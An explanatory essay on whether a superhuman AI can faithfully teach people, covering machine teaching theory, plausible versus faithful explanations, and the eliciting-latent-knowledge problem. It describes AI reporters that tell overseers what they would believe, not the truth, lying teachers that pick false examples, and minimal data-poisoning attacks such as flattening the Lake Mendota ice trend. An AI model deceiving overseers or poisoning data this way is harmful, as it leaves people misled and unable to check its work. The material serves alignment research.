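# Can a Much More Capable AI Faithfully Teach Humans What It Knows?

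## What faithful teaching is, and how it differs from help and persuasion

Computer programs have beaten the best human players at chess for decades and at the board game Go for about ten years, and artificial intelligence (AI) now also proves open mathematical conjectures. Such systems must hold, in some form, knowledge that people lack, but they may not be able to teach it. Strong players often make poor coaches, and even a fluent coach can leave a pupil with an explanation that has little to do with how the coach plays. Faithful teaching requires both that the learner can afterwards do more alone and that what the learner has come to believe is what the teacher knows.

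### The machines

Nearly all these systems are neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple units. The units are joined by connections whose strengths are adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the network makes a mistake, over an enormous number of examples. Nobody writes the rules the network ends up following. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a network that processes images. Its first layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces. What the network has learned is therefore in its weights and the activity they produce, and no one can look it up there as they would in a manual.

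A language model is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. With further training it can hold a conversation or write a proof. In much of this further training, the model produces answers, each answer is rewarded or penalised, and the model's weights are adjusted to make rewarded answers more likely. The reward may depend on what human raters like, or on something a computer can check, such as the answer to a maths problem. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned from the results of games against itself, and a reward for winning does not push a program towards ideas that a person could follow.

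Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. The safety report includes a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately said "sugar cube", while one that wrote out its reasoning considered a pencil and a candle before answering "coffee bean". Such steps can leave out whatever actually produced the answer, so readers can't assume that the steps are the model's reasons or that they can serve as a lesson.

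### What machines know and people do not

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) divides human and machine knowledge into overlapping sets. H is what humans know, including the abilities that rest on that knowledge, and M is the same for the machine. M∩H is what both know, H−M is what only humans know, and M−H is what only the machine knows. The paper's example from M−H is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, and the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and people still discuss it.

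Schut and colleagues argue that most research that looks inside neural networks tries to "shoehorn" M into M∩H, the knowledge that machines and humans share. Researchers start with a human idea and check whether the network has it, so they are unlikely to find an idea that no person has yet had. Schut and colleagues instead searched M−H, the knowledge that only the machine has, and then taught what they found to four chess grandmasters. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and the sign that someone has it is that it helps them with a task. For example, a person who knows what a beak is can pick out the beaks on birds.

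To apply this picture to teaching, we also need to consider what the particular learner knows, because H includes everything that any human knows. When a language model teaches a schoolchild fractions, the material is new to the child but lies in M∩H, so any maths teacher can look over the lesson and spot a mistake. When a lesson comes from M−H, no human already knows the material, so no teacher can check it this way.

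### Teaching, help and persuasion

Teaching means changing a learner so that they do better, without help, on cases that were not in the lesson. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, also emphasized performance when he distinguished weak from "ultra-strong" machine learning in 1988. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts, a weak system only gets better at prediction as it sees more data. An ultra-strong system also communicates what it has found to people, and the test is whether they can use it correctly.

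When an AI helps someone, it does the task and the person gets the result. That is fine for someone who wants a tax return filed and doesn't want to learn tax law. But help is easy to mistake for teaching, because in both cases the person's work improves while the AI is there. The difference shows in an unaided test, which the learner takes after the lesson without the AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 354 people worked on fraction problems, 191 of them with an AI assistant that would give a solution to anyone who typed "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three further problems. The people who had had the assistant did worse on this unaided test than those who had not.

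Access to AI can also build skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes Contractor and Reyes's supervised study of 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average student past another tenth of the class. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In other experiments, with 1,222 participants in all, assistance harmed later performance, mostly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Participants chose how to use the AI, so keener students may simply have preferred explanations. Still, the same program seems able to teach some people and only help others, depending on what they ask for.

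Persuasion is the hardest of the three to define. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* (McKenna, 2025) uses the word in its ordinary wide sense, in which persuasion aims to change someone's attitude, rationally or not. Every teacher persuades in that sense, since a pupil who learns that seven eights are 56 also comes to believe it. A narrower sense is more useful here, in which persuasion means changing what someone believes by means that would work about as well if the belief were false. *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, a 2017 essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, contains a similar idea. A health agency can make a moving documentary about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make an equally moving one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. Good film-makers will presumably convince their audiences whatever the facts are. The essay calls logical argument an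 "asymmetric weapon" because it is stronger in the hands of those who are right.

One can test a lesson by imagining the same methods used to teach the opposite claim, and asking how much less convincing they would be. A proof that the learner checks line by line would lose nearly all its force, while a confident tone would lose hardly any. Most real lessons use both kinds of method.

### Two questions to ask of any lesson

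We can judge teaching by asking whether the learner can now handle unseen cases alone, and whether what the learner believes matches what the AI knows. The second question rests on a distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) urged this distinction on researchers who build explanations of language software. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing, while a faithful one matches the reasoning that actually led to the output or, in teaching, what the AI knows about the subject. An explanation can have either property without the other. A faithful explanation can also be false, as when an AI misjudges a chess position and accurately reports its mistaken reasons.

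The two questions give four combinations, all of which occur between people.

| | The learner's belief matches what the teacher knows | The learner's belief does not match |
|---|---|---|
| **The learner does better alone** | A driving instructor has a pupil brake before the bend, and explains that a tyre has only so much grip to share between braking and turning. The pupil copes with bends she has never seen. | A cook tells an apprentice to brown meat first "to seal in the juices". The apprentice's roasts improve, but the cook knows that browning adds flavour and seals nothing. |
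| **The learner does no better** | An engineer explains bicycle riding through the equations of motion. Every line is correct. The child can repeat the gist, and falls off. | A mechanic blames a rattle on the gearbox, fluently, knowing that the cause is a loose bracket. The customer pays and is no wiser about the next rattle. |

The cook's story is a useful fiction. It counts as teaching, since the apprentice does cook better, but not as faithful teaching. The false reason does no harm until a case comes up where the true one would lead to a different choice. An apprentice who believes that browning seals the meat will think it has to come first, and will refuse to brown a roast at the end, which works just as well. A transfer test, an unaided test on problems of a different kind from those in the lesson, might expose this mistake, but more tests on ordinary roasts would not.

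Jacovi and Goldberg constructed a research example of the same thing. Hypothetical software claims to highlight the words that drove a model's answer, but it highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they trust the model at the right moments and do better at their task. Yet the highlights don't show what drove any answer. Jacovi and Goldberg admit that the case is extreme, but the effect needs only some correlation between how convincing an explanation looks and how often the model is right. Better task performance is therefore not evidence that an explanation shows what drove the model's answer.

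The engineer's lecture is a true account that nobody can follow, and such an account can leave learners worse off than no help. Lun Ai and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, gave people rules for simple two-person games that a program had worked out. Learners did significantly better than people who taught themselves when the rules fell within what the researchers call a cognitive window (roughly, simple enough for a person to hold in mind and apply), but significantly worse than people with no machine help when the rules fell outside it.

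The remaining case is the mechanic, whose explanation is only plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there. This makes sense because a judge with no explanation would at least know that one was missing.

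Both questions are matters of degree. Any explanation short enough to use leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and would ask instead whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. The second question is much harder to answer. People cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because they would need to understand the model already, and then they would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree from one task or model to the next. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis from November, still treats the problem as open.

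### Three kinds of capability gap

The capability gap is how far the AI exceeds the learner, and it has more than one dimension. Schut and colleagues name three possible sources of a machine's superiority: new ways of reasoning over knowledge that people already have, knowledge that people do not have, and greater computing power. When the machine teaches, these correspond to gaps between it and the learner in skill, concepts and amount of reasoning, respectively.

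When the gap is in skill, teacher and learner share the same concepts, but the teacher uses them better. A club player and a chess program can both recognise a sacrifice, but the program is far better at telling when one works. Presumably the teacher can narrow this gap as human coaches do, with well-chosen examples and practice a little beyond what the learner can manage alone. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, hope that a language model that tracks what its user knows could find that level of difficulty and adjust to it in conversation.

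If the AI relies on distinctions that the learner does not have, more practice with familiar ideas is not enough. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, describe two kinds of unfamiliar distinction. People can understand the first kind once they hear it, though they were unlikely to think of it themselves. The second kind, if it exists, corresponds to no adequate human concept. A researcher might locate such a distinction inside a network, alter it and measure the effects, and still be unable to say what it is about. Their formal argument shows only that possible distinctions outnumber finite descriptions. They acknowledge that whether trained models use any distinctions people cannot express is an empirical question. For concepts that people can acquire, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *Position: We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*,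 propose coining new words.

A gap in volume can exist even when every step is clear. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes a 166-page machine-built proof that, as far as anyone knew in September, nobody had read in full, and anticipates proofs too long and tangled for a person to understand in a lifetime. The remedy would be compression. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026), Letovsky, a computer scientist, offers mathematicians the conjecture that a proof's comprehensibility depends largely on its size relative to a shared library of definitions and results, so that a well-chosen definition makes it shorter and easier to grasp. If he is right, some gaps in volume come from missing concepts, and the right new concept would close them. Other gaps may not shrink at all. Schut and colleagues left computing power out of what they call superhuman knowledge, and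 a program that wins only by examining more positions may have nothing compact to teach. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) treats the "bandwidth of the human mind" as a bottleneck that remains however powerful AI becomes.

### What depends on the answer

One possible benefit of teaching is new human knowledge. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the earlier version of the chess paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) give the example of a system that diagnoses cancer better than any doctor. Its diagnoses are already useful, but if doctors also learned the rationale, they could apply it in situations the system never met and perhaps build on it. People do not automatically learn from a system's discoveries. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, but according to *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of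 Machine Discoveries* (2025), its discoveries had not led to new human intuitions, unlike those of AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

The other is oversight. People who must judge an AI's work need to understand it, and relying on AI can weaken that understanding. The AI company Anthropic reported in 2026 on a trial in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI assistance. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on finding and explaining faults in code. The researchers had weighted the quiz towards these skills because people need them to check AI-written code.

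Kim and colleagues argue for using models as teachers now, while the models are mostly cooperative and little of their knowledge is beyond human understanding, so that people do not fall further behind. They concede that their approach may not suit a model that sets out to deceive. An overseer of such a model would need a way to check its lessons without relying on the model's own claims.

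## Choosing what to show a learner: the theory of machine teaching

The simplest lesson is a set of examples with the answers attached. A geologist who wants students to tell igneous rocks from sedimentary ones can hand out labelled specimens and let the students work out the difference. Machine teaching is the mathematical study of how to choose such examples. The teacher already knows the target, which is the rule or skill the learner should acquire, and looks for the examples that will lead a given learner to it with the least effort.

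The geologist example comes from *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018), which also points out that a teacher can choose good examples without being able to state the rule behind them. A neural network whose knowledge is in its weights is in roughly that position, and Schut and colleagues relied on this when they selected chess positions to show to grandmasters.

### How many examples a rule takes

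Suppose a scale runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, which makes 1,001 points, and the rule is "positive from 0.600 up". The learner knows the rule has this form but must find where the positive points begin.

If the examples are random, the learner can't be sure of the boundary until she has seen both 0.599 (negative) and 0.600 (positive), which takes about 1,500 draws on average. If she can choose which points to ask about, ten questions are enough, because each answer halves the possibilities. She asks about 0.500, hears "negative", discards everything up to there, asks about 0.750, and so on. A teacher who knows the rule needs to show her only the examples 0.599 and 0.600. On a grid a thousand times finer, the learner would need more than a million random examples on average, or about twenty questions, but the teacher would still need only two examples.

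Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned this count into a general measure. Start with a class C of rules that the learner considers possible. A lesson T teaches the rule c if c is the only rule in C that fits every example in T. The teaching dimension of the class is then

td(C) = max over rules c in C of (the size of the smallest lesson T that teaches c).

Each rule has a shortest lesson, the smallest set of examples that eliminates every other rule. The teaching dimension is the length of that lesson for the rule that needs the most examples. For the threshold rules it is two. Goldman and Kearns require the lesson to work for any learner who considers only rules that fit the examples. Without this requirement, teacher and learner could agree that showing the 600th point, whatever its label, means "rule number 600", and every rule would take one example.

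Some very simple classes are hard to teach. Suppose at most one of 100 jars contains poison. One example teaches that jar 37 is the poisonous one, but teaching that all the jars are safe takes all 100, because each safe jar rules out only one alternative. Goldman and Kearns suggest teaching a neighbouring rule and then listing the cases it gets wrong. The teacher would say that jar 37 is poisonous, then correct this by saying that it is safe. This is much shorter, and people teach spelling in a similar way, but the teacher starts by saying something they know to be false.

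Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, proved a stronger limit. Some rules have short formulas built only from "and" and "or", yet the number of examples needed to teach them grows exponentially with the size of the problem. For large problems, no feasible set of examples would identify such a rule, so it is better to state the formula, provided that the learner understands its terms.

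### The lesson has to fit the learner

Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, wrote the teacher's task as an optimisation problem:

choose D to minimise R(θ̂) + η·E(D), where θ̂ = A(D).

Here D is the set of examples and A is the learner's way of drawing conclusions, so θ̂ is what the learner believes after the lesson. R measures how far that belief is from the target θ\*, for instance by the squared distance ‖θ̂ − θ\*‖². E measures how demanding the lesson is, for instance by the number of examples or the effort of studying them, and η sets how heavily that counts. To compare two lessons, the teacher has to predict what the learner would conclude from each. This makes the best lesson hard to compute in general, and the result is only as good as the teacher's assumptions about A, which are called the learner model.

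The threshold lesson can fail badly when the teacher has the wrong model of the learner. Suppose the learner thinks in intervals and picks the smallest one that fits the examples. Goldman and Kearns also discuss this habit in their comparison with earlier work. Told that 0.599 is negative and 0.600 is positive, this learner accepts only 0.600 and is wrong about all 400 points above it, even though both examples were true and were the ideal lesson for the learner the teacher had in mind.

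A teacher who knew about the habit would show 0.600 and 1.000, both positive, and the smallest interval containing them would be exactly right. But the original learner would learn little from these two examples, since any threshold from 0 to 0.600 fits them. Showing all three points, 0.599, 0.600 and 1.000, works for both learners. A teacher who is unsure about the learner can often add a few examples so that the lesson works either way.

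For some learners, the best example is a false one. Zhu and colleagues describe a learner who estimates the slope of a line through the origin and cautiously shrinks every estimate towards zero. If the true slope is 1, a moderately cautious learner who sees the true example x = 1, y = 1 concludes that the slope is 1/2. The false example x = 1, y = 2 leads the same learner to exactly 1. A teacher who only minimises the distance to the target will therefore lie, much as a parent might exaggerate a danger to a child who discounts warnings. But the same false example gives the wrong slope to learners who shrink their estimates by a different amount. A learner with twice the shrinkage penalty concludes 2/3, and one who does not shrink estimates concludes 2. An honest teacher could instead show x = 10, y = 10, which brings the moderately cautious learner to 0.99. Honesty has to be added to the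 problem as an extra constraint, and Zhu and colleagues separate honest teachers, who must label every example correctly, from lying ones, who may attach any label.

Classical theory assumes that learners can apply any rule they consider to an example without error. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) drops this assumption. Suppose the target is "numbers ending in 7" and the teacher shows 27. This should rule out "prime numbers", since 27 = 3 × 9, but a learner who mistakes 27 for a prime will keep that rule. Showing that 13 does not belong would be safer, because hardly anyone doubts that 13 is prime. The opposite mistake, thinking an example breaks a rule when it fits, is worse for a learner who permanently discards each rule as soon as it seems not to fit, because the learner may discard the correct one. The paper therefore requires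 only that, with probability at least p, the learner ends up with a rule that agrees with the target on at least a fraction q of cases.

They tested the idea with a small language model, GPT-5-nano, as the learner. It had to work out from one number which of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 was the intended divisor. When the model made few errors in checking the number's divisibility, it picked the wrong divisor less than 10% of the time. A teacher who ignored these errors could choose numbers on which the model failed more than half the time, or even every time. Stronger models made almost no errors on this task, so the result matters mainly for learners working near the limit of their ability, as most human pupils are.

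The two ideal threshold examples, 0.599 and 0.600, are also the hardest pair for a person to tell apart by eye, so it is not surprising that the gains with people are smaller than the theory suggests. Zhu reports a 2014 experiment by Patil and colleagues in which people learned to divide a line at its midpoint. The researchers chose examples using a model of a learner with limited memory. People who studied these examples classified 72.5% of test items correctly, against 69.8% for people who studied random ones. The difference was statistically significant, but small compared with the theoretical gain of replacing a thousand examples with two.

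### Learners who expect a helpful teacher

The learners so far treat examples as facts that happen to have come their way. People usually know when someone is teaching them, and they ask themselves why the teacher chose this example. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this with two equations. P(h) is how likely the learner thought the hypothesis h was before the lesson, and d is the data that the teacher shows:

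P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h)

In the teacher's equation, a teacher who wants to convey h favours the data that would make the learner believe h most strongly. The number α sets how strongly the teacher favours the best data, and Shafto and colleagues use α = 1 throughout. The learner's equation is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, with the assumption that a helpful teacher chose the data. Each equation depends on the other's result, so one solves them by starting from a guess and computing each in turn until the values stop changing.

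Suppose an electrician is teaching an apprentice about a red wire and a blue wire. Either only the red wire is live or both are, and the apprentice thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. The electrician will demonstrate one live wire. If she picks at random among the live wires, she will always show red when only red is live, and half the time when both are. An apprentice who sees red should then assign a probability of 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3 to only red being live.

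A helpful electrician would see that red is a poor example when both wires are live, because it would leave the apprentice only 1/3 confident of the truth, whereas blue would make the apprentice certain. With α = 1, she picks each example in proportion to the confidence it would produce, so she shows red with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + 1) = 1/4. An apprentice who knows this draws a stronger conclusion from red, which the electrician can then take into account when choosing an example, and so on.

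| Round of reasoning | Chance that she shows red if both wires are live | Apprentice's belief, on seeing red, that only red is live |
|---|---|---|
| Start (random choice) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 6/7 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/9 |

The belief approaches certainty as the rounds continue. If only the red wire is live, the apprentice learns quickly, since one who assumed random demonstrations would need to see the red wire three times to become 8/9 sure. But if both wires are live and the electrician was careless or wanted to mislead, the same trust leads the apprentice astray. After one demonstration of the red wire, the trusting apprentice gives the truth a probability of 1/9, while one who assumed random demonstrations would give it 1/3. The trusting apprentice may then touch the live blue wire, even though the electrician said nothing false.

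Shafto and colleagues found that people reason roughly like this. In one experiment, participants saw a rectangle and chose points to help someone else infer it. After adjustment for area, 87% of the points they placed inside it were in the corners. Other participants had the reverse task of guessing a rectangle from two points inside it. Those who believed a teacher had chosen the points tended to draw a rectangle with the points at its corners, while those who had picked the points themselves did not.

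In another experiment, researchers misled some participants about how their examples had been chosen. All participants saw three objects from an unfamiliar category, each with a line of a certain length, and judged which other lengths belonged. The misled participants saw randomly drawn objects but were told that a teacher had selected them. They accepted a narrower range of lengths than any other group, including people who saw random objects and knew they were random. The false belief about where the examples came from was enough to change what people learned. The researchers measured the spread of people's answers but did not score them as right or wrong.

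The equations describe human teaching less well than they describe human learning. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, a 2025 experiment, learners used sample necklaces to work out the recurring patterns they were built from. Examples chosen by the Bayesian model taught them more than random ones did, but examples chosen by other people improved on random choice by about twice as much as the model's. The equations presumably leave out something that human teachers know about what other people notice.

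### Teaching a learner whose workings are unknown

Nobody can write down A for a real person. Zhu and colleagues call a learner a black box if the teacher sees only the results of each lesson, and a gray box if the teacher knows roughly how the learner learns but not the details. Either way, the teacher can find out more by asking questions. In the threshold example, one question is enough. After showing 0.599 and 0.600, the teacher asks about 0.900. The threshold learner answers "positive" and the interval learner answers "negative", so the teacher knows whether to add 1.000 to the lesson.

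*Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu et al., 2017) studies teachers who choose examples one at a time based on the learner's current performance, aiming to reach the target quickly. A follow-up, *Towards Blackbox Iterative Machine Teaching*, proves that a teacher who cannot fully observe the learner, and uses "exams" to estimate its state, can still make it improve faster than ordinary data would. A teacher can also do without a model of the learner by trying different lessons and keeping those after which learners do better. Training a model on rewards based on a learner's results uses the same idea.

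*Novel and optimized mouse behavior enabled by fully autonomous HABITS* describes machine teaching for mice, which can't explain how they learn. After each trial, a program refits a simple statistical model of the mouse to all the choices it has made. The program then uses the model to predict how each possible next trial would change the mouse's behaviour, and runs the trial that should bring it closest to the desired behaviour.

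Checking learners' understanding along the way seems to help people too. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) reports a user study in which people learned how an AI acts by watching demonstrations. When the lessons included tests, feedback and remedial teaching, the gap between people's test answers and the best possible answers was 43% smaller than under a baseline method. Because the lessons taught the AI's own way of acting, better answers also meant that people had a more accurate picture of the AI.

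A learner model can also go out of date. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) uses the term "teacher-model drift" for a growing mismatch between what the learner believes and what the teacher thinks the learner believes. It arises when another teacher takes over, or when the learner draws an unexpected conclusion. The teacher then wastes time on things the learner already knows. The paper analyses machine learners with alternating teachers, but the same problem arises when a human pupil reads ahead.

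An AI can be a poor stand-in for a human learner. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people to use the halving strategy from the threshold example to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 taught themselves from feedback, 62 also read explanations written by language models, and 42 read short explanations by experts. The researchers tested everyone on circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list, and found no significant difference between the groups on any of them. Yet language models acting as judges had scored the machine-written explanations above the hand-made templates from earlier studies, some of which had helped people learn.

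The experts' explanations did help the people who had done well on their first attempt, at least on circuits. This comes from an exploratory analysis of 56 people, so the finding needs to be replicated. Ai and colleagues suspect that length made the difference, because the experts gave little more than the core decision rule and the AI judges did not penalise wordiness.

### The same optimisation describes data poisoning

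In data poisoning, an attacker alters a machine's training examples so that it learns something useful to the attacker. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) showed that the attacker solves the same problem as the teacher, with "a direct mapping from teacher to attacker". R now measures the distance between what the machine learns and what the attacker wants it to learn, and E measures how much the attacker has to change the data, since large changes are easier to notice.

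One of their demonstrations uses records of how many days a year Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen between 1900 and 2000. A straight line fitted to the real data slopes downwards by about 0.1 days a year, a sign of warming. Mei and Zhu computed the smallest change to the data that would make the line flat, so that a learner that trusts the record would find no trend. If the change is measured by the sum of the squared adjustments, the best attack alters all 101 yearly figures a little. If it is measured by the total number of days altered, the best attack changes only the last figure, but by a lot. Mei and Zhu hope such results can be used for defence, because an analyst could first check the data points that an ideal attacker would alter.

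The equivalence matters for faithful teaching because the problem takes θ\* as given, and the mathematics is the same whether θ\* is true or false. To teach the threshold learner the false rule "positive from 0.700 up", a teacher again needs two examples, 0.699 negative and 0.700 positive. Optimising examples is therefore by itself a method of persuasion, and an AI that improves at it becomes better at both teaching and deceiving.

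Requiring true labels helps because it rules out the false label on 0.699, and no set of correctly labelled points could make the threshold learner discard the true rule. But the interval learner and the electrician's apprentice both went wrong on true examples, so a faithful teacher also has to choose examples that do not exploit the learner's assumptions. The optimisation does not impose these constraints or make θ\* match what the AI knows. Both have to come from how people build and train the teacher, or from checks that do not depend on it. A geology student can do some of the checking herself by putting a drop of acid on a specimen labelled "limestone" to see whether it fizzes, but a chess player told that a baffling move is best has no such test unless she can work out for herself why the move is good.

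## When the AI's knowledge does not fit human concepts

The learner in the threshold example already knew what a threshold was and only had to learn where it lay. But an AI that predicts well may rely on variables that people have no words for, so someone has to translate its knowledge before people can learn it. Such a translation is hard to check, because a bad one can match a good one on every question that people can answer themselves.

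### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, sets out this problem. Latent knowledge is what a model has worked out internally but does not report. In the report's example, an AI guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The AI's predictor uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate samples of predicted footage, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI carries out the actions whose predicted footage that model rates highest.

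Many of these action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might keep thieves out, while another might let the diamond be stolen and put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the footage would look equally good. To predict that the camera would still show a diamond, the predictor must have represented the trick in some form. Researchers could therefore attach a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that its answers are also true in the harder ones.

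Training could produce either of two reporters. The "direct translator" finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, for instance, the translator searches those points for the diamond and answers "in the room" or "in the thief's bag". The "human simulator" takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor and answers with what a person who saw them would conclude.

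| What happens | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief carries it off in full view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it and leaves a crooked picture in front of the camera | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect picture | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

People can label the first three cases correctly, and both reporters get them right. The reporters differ only on the last case, where the label would be wrong. The label is whatever a person concludes, so a good human simulator always matches it, while the direct translator differs from it wherever the person is mistaken. Training that penalises every answer that differs from the label would therefore penalise the direct translator for answering truthfully in cases that fool people. If training leaves those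 cases out, both reporters score the same.

The human simulator would explain a chess move by saying what a good commentator would say. The pupil would find the explanation plausible, but it might have nothing to do with why the program plays the move. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the simulator gives the answers that training rewarded.

### Remedies and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues look for remedies by playing a game on paper. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" looks for any conceivable case in which the method would produce a bad reporter.

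One proposal is to get labels from someone who knows more than the footage shows. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels the footage truthfully. Suppose a person could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the case wrong. A reporter that imitates an observer who checks all 100 flaws gets it right, but would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

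AI assistants could help people learn that physics first. The breaker replies that training a network to predict may take far less computation than working out an explanation people can follow. For example, a program that predicts how proteins fold might take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. With limited computation, the reporter could imitate the best-informed person that this computation can produce, and fail on anything that person doesn't understand.

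Other remedies penalise features that a human simulator is expected to have, such as complexity. The simulator needs a whole model of how people think, whereas the translator needs only a kind of dictionary, so a penalty on complexity should favour the translator. But the dictionary gets longer as the AI's concepts move away from human ones, for instance from solid objects to molecules, atoms and fields, while the model of people stays the same size. Beyond some point, imitating people is simpler than translating, so this penalty works least well where the gap in concepts is widest.

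One could also penalise a reporter for waiting until the predictor has worked out what the camera will show, since the diamond's fate should be settled earlier in the computation. The breaker imagines a thief who first rigs the camera perfectly and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though its fate is still undecided. A reporter under pressure to answer early can therefore answer "safe" at that point, based on what people will believe.

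In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes. One winner suggested requiring answers to change smoothly. In one example, a thief puts up a fake screen faster on each of ten attempts, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of the camera. The human simulator answers "stolen" nine times and then "safe", although almost nothing has changed. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting "not" into a sentence barely changes the network but reverses the sentence's meaning, so the truthful reporter's answers would jump too.

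A remedy loses this game if it fails in a single conceivable case, so the counterexamples do not show that it would usually fail. Christiano put the chance that some method works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%. Researchers have since built reporters of a kind. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models that take in another model's internal activity and answer plain-language questions about it, such as what secret word the other model is hiding. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. When researchers already know the secret word, they are also testing the reporter on a question they can answer themselves.

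### Searching for a text that people can use

Christiano and Beth Barnes, another researcher in the field, also developed a way to give people the AI's knowledge directly. In imitative generalisation, an AI searches for a text z that lets people predict well. The best text is the one with the highest value of

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

Here P(z) is how plausible people find the text z, and P(y | x, z) is the probability that people who accept z would assign to the correct answer y in case x. The sum runs over all cases with known answers. Nobody could rate millions of texts, so models learn to imitate the ratings people would give.

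Suppose that in a set of labelled photographs every poisonous mushroom happens to stand beside a birch. The rule "poisonous mushrooms grow near white bark" then fits the photographs as well as "poisonous mushrooms have a ring on the stem", and a network trained in the ordinary way might learn either. Suppose instead that each rule is written out as text and scored on how plausible people find it and how well they label the photographs with it. If people find the ring rule 100 times as plausible, it scores higher by log 100 and is chosen. People can then use it to label photographs from a pine forest.

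The method assumes that a text can express what the network has learned. This is doubtful even for mushrooms, because people learn to recognise many things more easily from examples than from descriptions, and a text containing everything a vision network has learned would be extremely long. One alternative is to let z be a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. Someone who could not see the photographs could still label them using a part marked "ring on stem", if the note was correct. The method also relies on people's sense of what is plausible, which is unreliable for a long text full of unfamiliar claims.

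Christiano and colleagues raise a further objection, which they call ontology mismatch. The text that best predicts the camera footage might describe only atoms, or something stranger, and never mention diamonds. People who adopted it would predict the footage very well but still not know how to tell whether the diamond was there. They might recognise the right correspondence between the text's terms and diamonds once they saw it, but the paper offers no general procedure for finding it.

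### Whether the concepts converge

The size of the mismatch is partly an empirical question. If capable models end up with concepts close to human ones, the translator can be simple, and a penalty on complexity might work after all.

The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even when they learn from different kinds of data. For example, a language model and an image model might both place wolves close to dogs and far from teapots. One suggested reason is that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" and extends the claim to the human brain, but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to.

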